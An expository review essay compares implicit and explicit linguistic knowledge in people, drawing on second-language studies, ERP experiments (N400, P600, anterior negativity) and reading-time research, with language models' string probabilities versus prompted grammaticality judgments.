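# Implicit and Explicit Linguistic Knowledge in Humans as an Analogy for Language Models

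## Using a language and judging it: the two kinds of knowledge

Linguists and psychologists divide a person's knowledge of a language into two kinds. Implicit knowledge shapes how people speak and understand, although they cannot state it or do not notice they are using it. Explicit knowledge is knowledge they are aware of and can consult, such as a grammar rule from a lesson. Most people have some of each, and the two do not always cover the same features of the language.

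Native speakers of English can ask "Where did she go?" without effort, but few who have never studied grammar could state the rule behind it, which they follow many times a day. The question word moves to the front, and the subject and auxiliary verb change places, with a form of "do" serving as the auxiliary if the plain sentence has none.

Some learners of a second language have the opposite trouble. In *Principles and Practice in Second Language Acquisition* (1982), the linguist Stephen Krashen describes "P", an adult with an honours degree in linguistics whose written English looked nearly native. In casual conversation, P still broke easy rules that she had consciously known for twenty years. According to Krashen, the typical slip is a missing *-s* in a sentence like "He goes to work every day." He compares P with "V", a student of English at a Californian university who used the language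 with considerable competence but admitted to knowing few or none of its rules. V thought grammar rules very useful for writing but added, "I don't know how to use them."

*Measuring Implicit and Explicit Knowledge of a Second Language* (Ellis, 2005) reviews several studies of larger groups that found mismatches in both directions. Green and Hecht asked 300 German learners of English to correct sentences containing errors and state the rule each one broke. The learners corrected 78% of the sentences but stated the right rule in only 46% of cases, although the university students among them stated it in 86%. Macrory and Stone studied British secondary pupils who had a fairly good understanding of the French perfect tense, which needs an auxiliary verb. The pupils usually supplied the auxiliary in a gap-filling exercise but usually left it out when they spoke or wrote freely, except in set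 phrases with *j'ai* ("I have").

Neither figure cleanly measures one kind of knowledge. Ellis points out that stating a rule requires some grammatical vocabulary and skill at explaining abstractions, and a learner may be well aware of a pattern while lacking both. The 46% therefore probably underestimates what the German learners knew explicitly. The 78% probably overestimates their implicit knowledge, because learners with unlimited time to correct a sentence can consult any rule they remember.

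### A short history of the distinction

The modern form of the idea owes much to Noam Chomsky. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), he argued that every speaker has internalised a grammar, a system of rules that assigns a structure to each of an unlimited number of sentences. He called this knowledge competence and its use in real situations performance, which is also affected by memory, attention and error. Speakers need not be aware of the rules and may be unable to become aware of them, and what they say about their own knowledge may be wrong. Chomsky compared the linguist to someone studying vision, who wants to explain what people see rather than their theories of why they see it. He still counted native speakers' introspections as evidence about the grammar. Speakers who describe a rule incorrectly can still judge well whether a sentence sounds right.

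Two years later the psychologist Arthur Reber studied something similar in the laboratory. He generated strings of letters from an artificial grammar, a small diagram of permitted paths in which each step adds a letter. Participants studied some of the strings without being told that they followed rules. Reber then told them that there were rules and asked them to sort new strings into grammatical and ungrammatical. People in such experiments typically get about 65% right, where guessing would give 50%, and they cannot say what the rules are. The encyclopedia entry *Implicit Learning* states that a vast number of later experiments have confirmed the result beyond doubt. The explanation is less settled. Reber thought that participants had unconsciously abstracted the rules, but *Synthetic grammar learning* reports experiments suggesting that conscious memory for pairs of letters may be enough.

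Krashen brought the contrast into language teaching as the distinction between acquisition and learning. Acquisition is "picking up" a language by understanding messages in it, and it leaves a person with a feel for correctness. Learning, in his narrow sense, is coming to know the rules consciously. He proposed that fluent speech comes from the acquired system and that learned rules serve only as an editor, which he called the Monitor. Speakers can use the Monitor only when they have time, are thinking about form and know the relevant rule. P could meet those conditions when writing, but mostly not in conversation.

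His boldest claim was that learning never turns into acquisition, however much a student practises. Many researchers disagree. Some hold that practice can turn an explicit rule into implicit knowledge. Others say it can do so only when the learner is developmentally ready, or only indirectly, by helping the learner notice a form in what other people say. Ellis wrote in 2005 that nobody had properly tested these positions, because the field had no agreed way to measure the two kinds of knowledge separately.

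### What an acceptability judgment is

An acceptability judgment is a speaker's stated verdict on whether a sentence sounds right. It is metalinguistic, meaning that the speaker is commenting on language rather than just using it. Linguists often speak of a grammaticality judgment when the question is whether the sentence obeys the grammar, but acceptability and grammaticality are different properties. For Chomsky, a sentence is acceptable if people find it natural and understand it at once, without pencil and paper. A sentence is grammatical if the rules of the language allow it.

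Chomsky's examples show how much grammaticality and acceptability can differ. "I called up the man who wrote the book" is fine. "I called the man who wrote the book that you told me about up" is awkward but breaks no rule. A sentence with the subject "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out" is even less acceptable. The phrase is grammatical because English allows one relative clause inside another, but the reader has to remember two unfinished clauses while working through a third and usually gets lost. Acceptability depends on memory limits, intonation and style as well as grammaticality. Chomsky doubted that anyone would find a test that picks out exactly the grammatical sentences.

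Linguists still rely on these judgments for practical reasons. Branigan and Pickering, who want to end the field's dependence on them, concede in *An experimental approach to linguistic representation* (2017) that they are convenient, because they require only a native speaker, and that they have led to many hypotheses. Judgments can also settle questions that recordings of speech cannot. A sentence may be missing from recordings because the grammar forbids it or because nobody had occasion to say it, and a linguist can ask a speaker which it is.

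Some of the weaknesses that Branigan and Pickering list can be fixed. Linguists have often asked a single informant, sometimes themselves, about a handful of sentences, and a proper experiment with many naive participants solves that problem. Other linguists reply that the informal method has produced few errors anyway. It is harder to tell what caused a judgment. Someone who calls a sentence bad may be reacting to a broken rule, an improbable combination of words, or the effort of understanding it. The person may also understand "grammatical" differently from the linguist who asked. Also, children under three cannot give usable judgments.

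Judging a sentence, then, does not always draw on explicit knowledge. The speaker states the judgment consciously, but the feeling behind it may come from rules the speaker could never put into words. Ellis found signs of this when he gave a set of tests covering 17 English structures. Scores on a timed judgment test grouped statistically with scores for repeating sentences aloud and telling a story. Without a time limit, scores on the ungrammatical sentences grouped with scores on a test of knowledge about grammar. He took the first group to reflect implicit knowledge and the second explicit knowledge. If he was right, people can draw on different knowledge to judge the same sentence, depending on how long they have to answer.

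### What follows when two measures disagree

Suppose a reader's brain responds differently to sentences with an agreement error, but the reader, asked a moment later, calls those sentences fine. The brain response is an online measure, meaning that researchers take it while the person is still processing the sentence, before the person judges it. Psychologists call it a dissociation when one measure shows sensitivity to a distinction and another does not.

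The reader may have implicit knowledge that never reaches the judgment, but a single body of knowledge could also explain the result. The reader may know the rule only weakly, well enough to shift an average brain response over many sentences but too weakly to change a yes-or-no answer. Or the reader may be biased towards answering "acceptable" whatever the sentence. In either case, the brain response would measure the same knowledge better than the judgment does. Green and Hecht's result could be explained in a similar way, since explaining a rule may just be harder than applying it.

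A double dissociation, in which some people do better at one task and others do better at the other, is stronger evidence because no single ranking of the tasks by difficulty fits both patterns. If explaining were simply the harder of two tasks that draw on the same knowledge, some people would correct errors without being able to explain them, but nobody would explain a rule well and then fail to use it. P did this, and so, more or less, did the British pupils who left out auxiliaries.

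Even this does not prove that the mind keeps two separate stores. A single store could produce failures in both directions, because speaking requires speed and explaining requires vocabulary. P made her errors in conversation, where she had little time to check herself. V and P are also individual cases, and the evidence of what V knew about rules comes from an interview. The German and British studies tested different languages with different tasks. A convincing double dissociation requires testing comparable people on the same sentences for both measures, and such studies are less common.

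### The same comparison in a language model

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Multiplying these values along a whole sentence gives its string probability. The number is tiny for any sentence of ordinary length, so researchers usually work with its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

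log P(w₁ … wₙ) = log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given", so that each term is the log probability of a word given the words before it.

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) illustrates two ways of finding out what a language model has learned. English requires "are" after the fragment "The keys to the cabinet" because the subject is "keys", but a model that had learned only to match the nearest noun would favour "is", because "cabinet" is singular. The direct method is to feed in the fragment and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word. The other method is to obtain a prompted judgment by putting the fragment inside a question, "What word is most likely to come next?", and seeing which of the two words the model favours as its answer.

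A model that did the second task perfectly would give the same probabilities both times, but nothing in its construction guarantees that. The model computes the probability of a word given all the text before it, and in the second case that text is a question about a fragment. The model has to link the question to the fragment, recover what it would have predicted after the fragment, and give the result as an answer. The same holds for whole sentences. A researcher can compare the string probabilities of "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", or can ask the model whether each is a good sentence of English and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

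Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* that answering questions about grammar takes more than knowing the grammar. A model trained on text with the word "grammatical" removed would have the same grasp of sentence structure, but it could not answer whether a sentence is "grammatical".

String probability has an impurity of its own. In the analysis that Hu and colleagues give, a string is probable for two reasons, because people often want to express its message and because it expresses that message without error:

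P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m)

Here *s* is the string, *m* is a possible message, *g* records whether the writer followed the grammar, and the sum runs over every combination of *m* and *g*. An ungrammatical string can be more probable than a grammatical one if its message is more common. GPT-2, a model from 2019, gave the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the correct "The moons emerge", presumably because people on Earth rarely write about several moons. Researchers therefore compare minimal pairs, two sentences that differ only in the feature under test, so that the message stays nearly constant. In all the models examined in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), the grammatical sentence in such pairs had the higher probability on average.

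String probability in a model is thus roughly like acceptability in people. Factors other than grammaticality affect it, but it is informative about grammaticality when the comparison is careful. Prompted judgments often disagree with string probabilities, a disagreement called the model gap, and the probabilities were generally the better guide in the six models that Hu and Levy tested. Hu and Levy suggest that the gap is a version of the distinction between competence and performance, with string probabilities as the competence. The linguist Roni Katzir had already argued against making this distinction in a model, because a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence and extra time would not help it. The parallel with people is also loose because implicit knowledge in a person is partly a matter of awareness, while the model gap is only a difference between two measurements.

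This raises two questions. The first is whether the human evidence should have led anyone to expect the gap in models, or whether the resemblance is superficial. The second is how far to trust the verdicts of raters if people's brains and speech habits register errors that their stated judgments miss. Raters are the people developers pay or ask to judge AI output, and developers use their verdicts to train and evaluate models.

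## Brain responses to errors that people accept

Much of the evidence that people register errors they go on to accept comes from electrodes on the scalp. When large groups of neurons near the brain's surface are active together, the voltage at the scalp shifts by a few millionths of a volt. The shift after a single word is too small to pick out from the rest of the brain's activity, so researchers present dozens of sentences with an error at a known word, along with matching correct sentences, and line up the recordings at the moment the critical word appears. Averaging the recordings for each type of sentence cancels most of the activity unrelated to the word and leaves a wave called the event-related potential, or ERP. Researchers then check whether the ERP for the errors differs from the ERP for the correct words.

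*Second-language learning and changes in the brain* (Osterhout, Poliakov and colleagues, 2008) describes a typical session. Learners of French read sentences one word at a time in the middle of a screen. Each word appeared for 350 milliseconds, followed by a 300-millisecond gap. About a second and a half after the last word, the learners judged whether the sentence was acceptable. Each person read 30 sentences with each type of error. The procedure gives both a measure taken during reading and an acceptability judgment for the same sentence from the same person.

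### The N400, the P600 and the early negativity

The N400 is one of three brain waves that matter for this literature. It is a negative wave that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word that does not fit the meaning of the sentence, as in "The cat will bake the food". It is also large for strings of letters that look like words but are not, and smaller for a word that follows a related one. Researchers generally think it reflects how hard it is to retrieve a word or fit its meaning into the context.

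The P600 is a positive wave that typically follows a grammatical error, as in "The cat will eating the food". It begins about 500 milliseconds after the incorrect word and lasts at least half a second. Researchers usually interpret it as a sign that the reader is going back over the sentence's structure to repair it. Some doubt that it is specific to grammar. Meulman, Stowe and colleagues (2014), in *An ERP study on L2 syntax processing*, note that many different conditions produce a P600 and that it may be a form of the P300, a positive wave that follows many kinds of rare or important events, linguistic or not.

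Grammatical errors sometimes also produce an earlier negative wave over the front of the head, often stronger on the left. It can start as early as 100 milliseconds after the word. Many researchers attribute this early anterior negativity to the automatic building of sentence structure, although others link it to working memory load. It appears less consistently than the P600, and some studies of native speakers do not find it.

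If the average brain waves for correct and incorrect sentences differ reliably, readers process the two differently in some way. Finding no difference is weaker evidence that they process them the same way. An effect may be too small to detect with 30 or 40 sentences, or half the participants may show a negative wave and the other half a positive one, so that the two cancel out in the group average.

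### Learners of Spanish

For evidence of a gap between brain responses and judgments, researchers most naturally turn to *Implicit and Explicit Measures of Sensitivity to Violations in Second Language Grammar* (Tokowicz and MacWhinney, 2005). Tokowicz and MacWhinney recorded ERPs while 20 native English speakers in their first four semesters of Spanish judged whether sentences were grammatical. They treated the judgments as mainly explicit because learners could think about the rules after reaching the end of a sentence. They treated the ERPs as automatic and implicit responses.

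The sentences tested three constructions, chosen for how they compare with English, the learners' first language (L1). Spanish, their second language (L2), marks tense much as English does. Both languages mark number, but English uses "the" for one boy or several, whereas Spanish changes the article, from *el niño* to *los niños*. English has no counterpart to Spanish gender agreement, which requires *una fiesta* ("a party") rather than *un fiesta* because the noun is feminine.

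Tokowicz and MacWhinney looked for a positive wave between 500 and 900 milliseconds after the critical word, when the P600 usually occurs. Tense errors produced one, gender errors produced a robust one, and number errors produced no reliable difference. They explain that an L1 rule helps when it matches the L2 rule and interferes when it conflicts. English has no rule for the gender of articles, so no L1 rule interferes in that case.

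According to the manuscript version of the paper, the learners judged 57.88% of the gender sentences and 70.38% of the number sentences correctly, where guessing would give 50%. They were therefore better at judging number, even though gender errors produced the clearest brain response and number errors produced no detectable one. This double dissociation is hard to explain if the only difference between the measures is that ERPs are more sensitive.

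The paper's summary and published abstract both state that accuracy was near chance for all constructions, although 70.38% is well above chance. Readers who know the study only from its abstract will come away with the simpler conclusion that the brain is sensitive to errors while people's judgments are little better than guessing.

It is also doubtful that gender accuracy was at chance. The score did not differ significantly from 50%, but that does not establish that there was no difference. With 20 people and an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level, a mean of 57.88% misses significance only if individual scores have a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points or more, which would mean that some learners did much better than guessing. For comparison, *Brain Networks of Explicit and Implicit Learning* reports an artificial-grammar experiment in which two groups of about 20 people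 scored 59% and 56%, with standard deviations of about 8 points. Both results were clearly above chance.

The Spanish learners probably had a slight ability to judge gender. A learner who knew the right answer for about one sentence in six and guessed at the rest would score 58% on average. Her ERP could then come partly from the sentences she knew, rather than from hidden knowledge. But one sentence in six would usually add only a small effect to the average, and the gender effect was robust. Partial knowledge could explain it more easily if a few learners knew the rule well and produced most of the brain response.

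The number result has several possible explanations too. Learners may have applied a classroom rule at the end of the sentence, when they had time to think, but not used it as they read. Or the brain response may have been too weak, or varied too much between people, to appear in an average over 20 people. Tokowicz and MacWhinney suggest that the demands of the judgment task might explain why their two measures gave different results.

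### French words after fourteen hours of class

Vocabulary provides a clearer case of a brain response without a matching judgment. *Neural correlates of second-language word learning* (McLaughlin, Osterhout and Kim, 2004) followed university students through their first nine months of French. At each of three sessions, the students saw pairs of letter strings and had to say whether the second was a French word. Some pairs were related in meaning, such as *chien* and *chat* ("dog" and "cat"), and others were unrelated. In the remaining pairs, the second item was a pseudoword such as *nasier*, made by changing one or two letters in the middle of a textbook word.

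The first session took place after an average of 14 hours of instruction. The students judged 61% of the related words, 62% of the unrelated words and 63% of the pseudowords to be real. Their d′ (d-prime), which measures how well someone tells two kinds of item apart after correcting for any bias towards one answer, was zero. Yet the pseudowords already produced a larger N400 than the real words.

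| Average hours of French | Related words called words | Unrelated words called words | Pseudowords called words | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 61% | 62% | 63% | 0.0 |
| 63 | 70% | 65% | 48% | 0.5 |
| 138 | 74% | 71% | 44% | 0.8 |

Two further results suggest that the early N400 difference came from exposure to French. Eight people who had never studied French took the same tests and showed no N400 difference at any session, so the pseudowords did not simply look stranger to English readers. McLaughlin and colleagues also found that the effect was larger in students who had attended more class before the first session, which ranged from 5 to 28 hours. Hours of class had a correlation of 0.72 with the size of the N400 difference, but only 0.09 with d′.

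The N400 might have reflected familiar spelling rather than familiar words, because the real words contained more of the four-letter sequences that were common in the textbook. McLaughlin and colleagues think whole words are the more likely explanation, but the frequencies of the words and of the sequences were almost perfectly correlated (0.99), which makes the two explanations nearly impossible to separate. Either way, the students' brains had registered something about French that their answers did not reflect. From the second session on, but not before, the N400 was smaller after a related word than after an unrelated one, a sign that the students had learned something about the words' meanings.

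The experiment tested word recognition, not grammar, and a trace of familiarity may have been enough to produce an N400. To answer yes or no, the students also had to decide how much familiarity was enough. McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that ERPs might track a continuous change in knowledge better than categorical judgments do. On this account, the students had a little of a single kind of knowledge, and the ERP detected it better than their answers did. The later paper *Neural changes underlying early stages of L2 vocabulary acquisition* also reports a rapid change in the brain response, with the N400 changing after less than four hours of training in Spanish vocabulary.

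### Native speakers who miss an error

Beginners might judge sentences poorly because they do not trust themselves. Native speakers do not have that problem, so Batterink and Neville (2013), in *The Human Brain Processes Syntax in the Absence of Conscious Awareness*, made native speakers of English miss obvious errors that they would normally catch. For example, "We drank Lisa's by brandy the fire in the lobby" has a preposition where a noun should be. The correct version was "We drank Lisa's brandy by the fire in the lobby".

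Participants heard a distracting short tone during every sentence and pressed a key as fast as possible to say whether its pitch was low, medium or high. On some trials the tone came 200 milliseconds before the critical word, so that participants were busy with the pitch when the error appeared. On others it came well after the word. At the end of each sentence they said whether it was grammatical. They caught 89% of the errors when the tone came late but only 51% when it came early. In both conditions they wrongly rejected 6% of the correct sentences.

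Batterink and Neville compared detected and undetected errors of the same type. In the ERP, detected errors produced the two waves expected from earlier studies, a negative wave at the front of the head between 100 and 400 milliseconds and a later positive wave towards the back. Undetected errors produced no late positive wave, but their early negative wave was at least as large (1.7 microvolts, against 1.1 for errors detected with a late tone and 0.9 for those detected with an early one).

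People also responded more slowly to a tone that came just before an undetected error (a median of 712 milliseconds) than to one that came just before a correct word (678 milliseconds). Because people had called both kinds of sentence grammatical, Batterink and Neville concluded that the error had interfered with the tone task without the participants noticing it.

The 34-millisecond delay is weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from comparing errors that people missed with correct sentences that they accepted, and people missed only about half the errors. They may have missed more of them when the tone was hard to identify. The difficult tone would then have caused both the missed errors and the slow tone responses, and the delay would not be evidence of unconscious grammar.

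Some of the early negativity could be a lingering response to the word before the critical word, "by". That earlier word is "Lisa's" in the sentence with the error and "brandy" in the correct sentence. Batterink and Neville found small differences that began before the critical word appeared, but they argue that these were brief, occurred at different times in different conditions and were much smaller than the main effects. This is reasonable, but a lingering response is more likely to affect a result that starts at 100 milliseconds than one that starts at 600.

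The researchers also had to exclude 21 of the 45 participants, which left 24. Two did not return for the second session, and 19 had too few usable trials in at least one condition. Anyone who caught nearly all the errors, or hardly any, was likely to be excluded for having too few usable trials.

Finally, an error counted as "undetected" if the participant called the sentence grammatical, and that judgment came several words after the error. Some people may have noticed an oddity and forgotten it while dealing with the tone. Others may have accepted sentences they were unsure about, which would fit how rarely participants rejected correct ones. The experiment still provides some of the best evidence that native speakers' brains respond to errors they accept, but it is less conclusive about whether those people were unaware of the errors as they read them.

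Jiménez-Ortega, Badaya and colleagues (2021), in *The Automatic but Flexible and Content-Dependent Nature of Syntax*, avoided that uncertainty by hiding the error. They showed 26 Spanish speakers sentences such as *La radio emite noticias* ("The radio broadcasts news"). They flashed an adjective between the noun and the verb for no more than 16 milliseconds, with a row of hash marks before and after it. Half the time the adjective had the wrong number, for instance the plural *conocidas* ("known") after the singular *radio*. In a test afterwards, no participant reported seeing any adjectives. When the visible sentence was correct, hidden errors still produced a larger negativity at the front of the head 330 to 430 milliseconds after the adjective. The effect was small, but it supports Batterink and Neville's central point, and the method does not depend on what people remember at the end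 of a sentence.

### Learners whose brain responses match their judgments

Among learners, brain responses and judgments often improve together. In *Individual differences reveal stages of L2 grammatical acquisition*, Tanner, McLaughlin and colleagues (2012) recorded ERPs to subject-verb agreement errors in native German speakers and in English speakers in their first or third year of college German. Native speakers and third-year students showed a large P600. The average for first-year students showed an N400 followed by a P600, as if each student had produced both responses.

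When Tanner and colleagues looked at individual first-year students, they found that very few showed the pattern seen in the group average. Most showed either an N400 or a P600, and averaging the two groups together produced the pattern. The response a student showed was also related to how well they judged the sentences. A researcher who saw only the averages could have concluded that the class as a whole had native-like brain responses and poor judgments. The same mistake is possible in any study that compares a group's average ERP with its average accuracy, including the Spanish study.

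The French learners in the study by Osterhout and colleagues appeared to go through these stages in order. The researchers followed 14 beginners for a year and reported detailed results for the seven who did best on the judgments. In verb errors such as *Tu adorez le français*, the verb has the ending for "vous" and should be *adores*. These errors produced an N400 after one month, but by four months a P600 had replaced it. Over the same period the learners' d′ for these sentences rose from 2.0 to 3.5. Osterhout and colleagues suggest that the learners first memorised which verb forms go with which pronouns, so that *tu adorez* was just an unfamiliar combination, and only later worked out a general rule. In *Tracking Syntactic Conflict between Languages over the Course of L2 Acquisition*, Mickan and Lemhöfer (2020) expected a P600 in Germans who had recently begun to learn Dutch, but found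 a similar N400-like response.

If this account is right, an ERP effect in a beginner may mean only that a pair of words is new to the beginner, not that the beginner has unconscious knowledge of a rule. These learners could also judge the sentences well from the first month, so their ERPs revealed no hidden knowledge, but they did show a change in how the learners processed the error.

Another study by the two researchers who ran the tone experiment found a more direct match between judgments and brain responses. They taught people a miniature language, and the learners who could not tell its correct sentences from its incorrect ones showed no P600. The Spanish gender result would lead one to expect the opposite.

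Learners can sometimes judge an error correctly before their brain responses reliably register it. The French learners also read sentences such as *Tu manges des hamburger*, which lacks the plural *-s*. Their d′ for this error rose from 0.5 to 1.6 over the year, and 1.6 is about what an unbiased person would get by answering 79% of the questions correctly. Yet their ERPs to correct and incorrect sentences did not differ robustly at any session. The ending is silent in spoken French, and English articles do not agree with nouns in this way. The ERP result resembles the one for number agreement in Spanish, although seven learners are too few to rule out a small effect.

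Meulman and colleagues found a similar mismatch in much more advanced speakers. They tested highly proficient speakers of Dutch who had a Romance first language and lived among Dutch speakers. These speakers did not show a native-like P600 to gender errors, whether they read the sentences or heard them. Their scores on an untimed test of Dutch noun gender did not predict the size of their brain response either. Gender in Dutch is hard to predict from the form of a noun, and people may know a word's gender without being able to retrieve it quickly enough to use it while listening. In this case, the learners' stated answers were the fuller measure of what they knew, because the ERPs better reflected what they could use in time.

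A 2024 review, *Can late language learners acquire second language grammar?*, describes the ERP results for late learners as controversial. The studies differ in the languages, the constructions and the learners' proficiency, and each of these can change the result. The studies agree more closely that ERPs can detect errors that judgments miss, and judgments can detect errors that ERPs miss, so neither measure is always more sensitive.

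### Equal scores and different brain responses

If ERPs were just a finer measure of how well someone knows a rule, people with equal test scores should have similar ERPs. Morgan-Short, Steinhauer and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Explicit and Implicit Second Language Training Differentially Affect the Achievement of Native-like...*, using an invented language, Brocanto2. Its 13 words form 1,404 possible sentences, each describing a move in a computer board game. For instance, *Blom neimo lu neep li praz* means "The square blom piece switches places with the neep piece."

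Participants received 13.5 minutes of either explicit or implicit training. The explicit group heard explanations of the grammar with 33 examples. The implicit group heard the same 33 examples and 94 more, with no explanations. Both groups then practised by making moves they heard described and describing moves they saw, and were told after each attempt whether they were right. The researchers recorded ERPs once participants reached low proficiency and again at the end of practice. Each time, participants judged sentences in which a word of the wrong type, such as a verb in place of an adjective, broke the word order.

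The analysis covered 16 people with explicit training and 14 with implicit training. Their judgments did not differ significantly at either stage, and both groups were roughly 90% accurate by the end. But early on, errors produced an N400 in the implicit group and no significant ERP effect in the explicit group. At the end, the implicit group showed an anterior negativity followed by a P600 and a further late negativity, a pattern typical of native speakers. The explicit group also showed a P600, but it was preceded by an anterior positivity.

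Similar scores can therefore come from different processing. With groups this small, the lack of a significant difference in the judgments does not prove that the groups judged equally well, and the implicit group improved more between the tests. A difference in skill is still an unlikely explanation for the ERPs, because the groups' waves differed in kind, not just in size. The design also avoided the problem with "Lisa's" and "brandy", because the same kinds of words came before the errors and the correct words across the experiment.

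A follow-up, *Second Language Processing Shows Increased Native-Like Neural Responses after Months of No Exposure*, retested the learners after months without using the language. The groups still differed. A negativity towards the front left of the head, 300 to 500 milliseconds after an error, appeared in people who had received implicit training but not in those who had received explicit training.

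The labels "explicit" and "implicit" describe what the participants heard in training, not what they ended up knowing. Someone who hears 127 examples and then practises with feedback may work out the rules consciously. The experiment shows that training affects how people process an error and gives some reason to link the anterior negativity with implicit learning, but it does not show that the implicit group was unaware of the rules.

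### Whether the P600 is an implicit measure

All these experiments use online measures, but a fast response can still depend on awareness. According to *Brain Responses before and after Intensive Second Language Learning*, researchers usually interpret a P600 in a learner as evidence that the learner has built a rule into real-time comprehension. This interpretation is about speed and leaves open whether the learner notices the error. Tokowicz and MacWhinney went further and treated their late positivity as an implicit response.

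The tone experiment is the main evidence against them, because the late positivity followed only the errors that people detected. Batterink and Neville concluded that it reflects explicit processing. Morgan-Short and colleagues also associate the P600 with controlled, conscious processing, and in their experiment it appeared after both kinds of training. The results from the miniature language and first-year German support the same interpretation, since the P600 depended on how well people could judge sentences.

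The tone experiment might have missed a weak P600. The early tone reduced the positivity even for detected errors, from 3.2 to 1.5 microvolts, so a smaller effect could have disappeared. Undetected errors also produced an unexpected second negativity from about 540 milliseconds, which might have hidden a small positive wave in the same period, since voltages at the scalp add together.

That late negativity also has an explanation that favours Batterink and Neville. Morgan-Short and colleagues describe a proposal that the normal response to a word-order error is one long negativity, which a P600 partly cancels while the P600 lasts. If undetected errors produce no P600, the negativity should continue uncancelled, much as it did. This explanation needs only two overlapping waves, so it is simpler than Batterink and Neville's bolder idea that conscious repair normally switches the automatic process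 off.

The best evidence on the other side comes from the hidden adjectives. Besides the early negativity, Jiménez-Ortega and colleagues found a weak positive wave resembling a P600 after errors that nobody had seen, and they cite a similar result from one of their earlier experiments. They rightly advise caution. The effect only just reached significance (p = 0.046), and a second statistical method did not confirm it. It appeared between 470 and 550 milliseconds after the adjective, which is early and brief for a P600, and it was further forward on the head than they expected. The verb was already on the screen by then, so the wave may partly be a response to the verb.

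On present evidence, the P600 alone should not count as an implicit measure. It is an online measure that usually accompanies noticing an error, so calling it implicit in a particular experiment requires separate evidence that participants were unaware of the error. The early anterior negativity is a better candidate because it has appeared after undetected errors and after invisible ones. However, it often fails to appear even when native speakers read obvious errors, so researchers can conclude little from its absence.

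A learner in the Spanish gender study may well have noticed that *un fiesta* looked odd and still accepted the sentence, because she had been wrong about Spanish before and did not trust the feeling. She would then have produced a P600 and a wrong answer without having any unconscious knowledge of gender. The brain response shows that the learners distinguished right from wrong articles as they read, more clearly than their answers did, but it does not show whether they were aware of the difference.

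## Reading times and eye movements

ERP experiments with learners often ask people to judge every sentence they read, which gives them a reason to look for errors. Researchers can avoid these judgments by measuring reading times. In self-paced reading, a participant sees a sentence with dashes in place of its letters. Each press of the space bar reveals the next word and hides the previous one, and the computer records the time between presses. Participants then answer a question about the content, so they read for meaning, and the researchers don't tell them that some sentences contain errors.

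Wagers, Lau and Phillips (2009), in *Agreement attraction in comprehension*, measured how much a simple agreement error slows native speakers of English. Their 32 participants read sentences in which a form of "be" either agreed with the subject or did not. They spent an average of 402 milliseconds on a correct verb and 447 on an incorrect one. The difference was larger on the next word, which was the same in both versions (374 against 477 milliseconds). Part of the reaction to a word often comes after the reader has pressed the key for the next word. Psychologists call this spillover, and because of it they usually examine the word after an error as well as the error itself. Participants still understood the sentences, answering about 97% of the questions correctly, with no reliable difference between correct and incorrect sentences.

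The two versions of each sentence differed only in the verb, so a reader who knew nothing about agreement should have read both at about the same speed. A reliable slowdown therefore suggests that the reader's knowledge of the rule affects reading as it happens. The review *Can late language learners acquire second language grammar?* adds that people spend so little time on each word that they are unlikely to be applying rules they know consciously. This is plausible but not certain, because participants in self-paced reading decide when to go on, so a suspicious one can stop and think.

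Eye-tracking comes closer to ordinary reading than self-paced reading does because the whole sentence stays visible. A camera records where the reader's eyes rest and for how long, so researchers can separate the time a reader first spends on a word from the time spent going back to it, which self-paced reading does not allow. Sagarra and Ellis (2013) gave learners of Spanish sentences like *Ayer el chico cocina* ("Yesterday the boy cooks"), in which the verb should be in the past tense. Learners whose first language was Romanian, which has rich tense endings, looked longer at the wrong verbs than learners whose first language was English.

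Eye movements can also show how people understand speech. Participants hear a sentence while looking at several pictures, and an early glance at the right picture suggests they have used a grammatical ending to predict the next noun. They never judge a sentence, but the task is repetitive, and some work out what the experiment is about and start using the endings deliberately. Suzuki used eye-tracking and self-paced reading to check what timed judgment tests measure.

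### Learners who know a rule but do not slow down

The psycholinguist Nan Jiang found learners who seemed to know a rule of English but did not react when a sentence broke it. In 2004 he compared native English speakers with proficient speakers whose first language was Chinese, which does not mark number with endings as English does. *An ERP Study on Attraction Effects in Advanced L2 Learners* (Bian, Zhang and Sun, 2021) describes one of his tests, which used correct sentences such as "The key to the cabinet is on the table" and "The key to the cabinets is on the table". Native speakers read the verb more slowly when a plural noun came just before it. The Chinese speakers showed no significant difference, and Jiang concluded that they were not using the plural ending as they read.

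His 2007 study tested the plural more directly, with sentences that lacked a necessary *-s*. Chinese learners of English who knew the rule did not slow down when the ending was missing. They did slow down when a verb was followed by the wrong kind of phrase, so inattention cannot explain the result.

Jiang's explanation is that learners can process an ending automatically only if their first language has an ending with the same meaning. He and three colleagues tested this in 2011 with phrases like "several of the board member". Proficient learners whose first language was Russian, which has plural endings, slowed down after the error, but learners whose first language was Japanese, which has no obligatory plural, did not. Jiang, Hu and Chrabaszcz later had people match sentences with pictures. Chinese speakers did not seem to think of "more than one" automatically when only a plural ending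 expressed it, but they had no difficulty when a separate word expressed it.

These results are the opposite of the Spanish gender result, where learners' brains responded clearly to errors that the learners judged poorly. Jiang's learners knew the rule when asked but apparently did not use it in time. This is what one would expect if they had explicit but not implicit knowledge of the plural.

However, as with ERPs, finding no effect is weak evidence that there is none. A significant slowdown in native speakers and a nonsignificant one in learners do not establish that the groups differ. That requires comparing the two slowdowns directly, which the 2004 study did not do.

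Another problem with the 2004 agreement test is that both types of sentence were correct. Wagers and colleagues found that native speakers read more slowly after any plural noun, whether or not a verb follows. So the slowdown in Jiang's native speakers may have been a delayed reaction to "cabinets" rather than a sign that they were checking agreement. His conclusion still partly holds, since learners who showed no such delay may not have been taking in the plural ending. But then the test provides little evidence about whether they could use the agreement rule.

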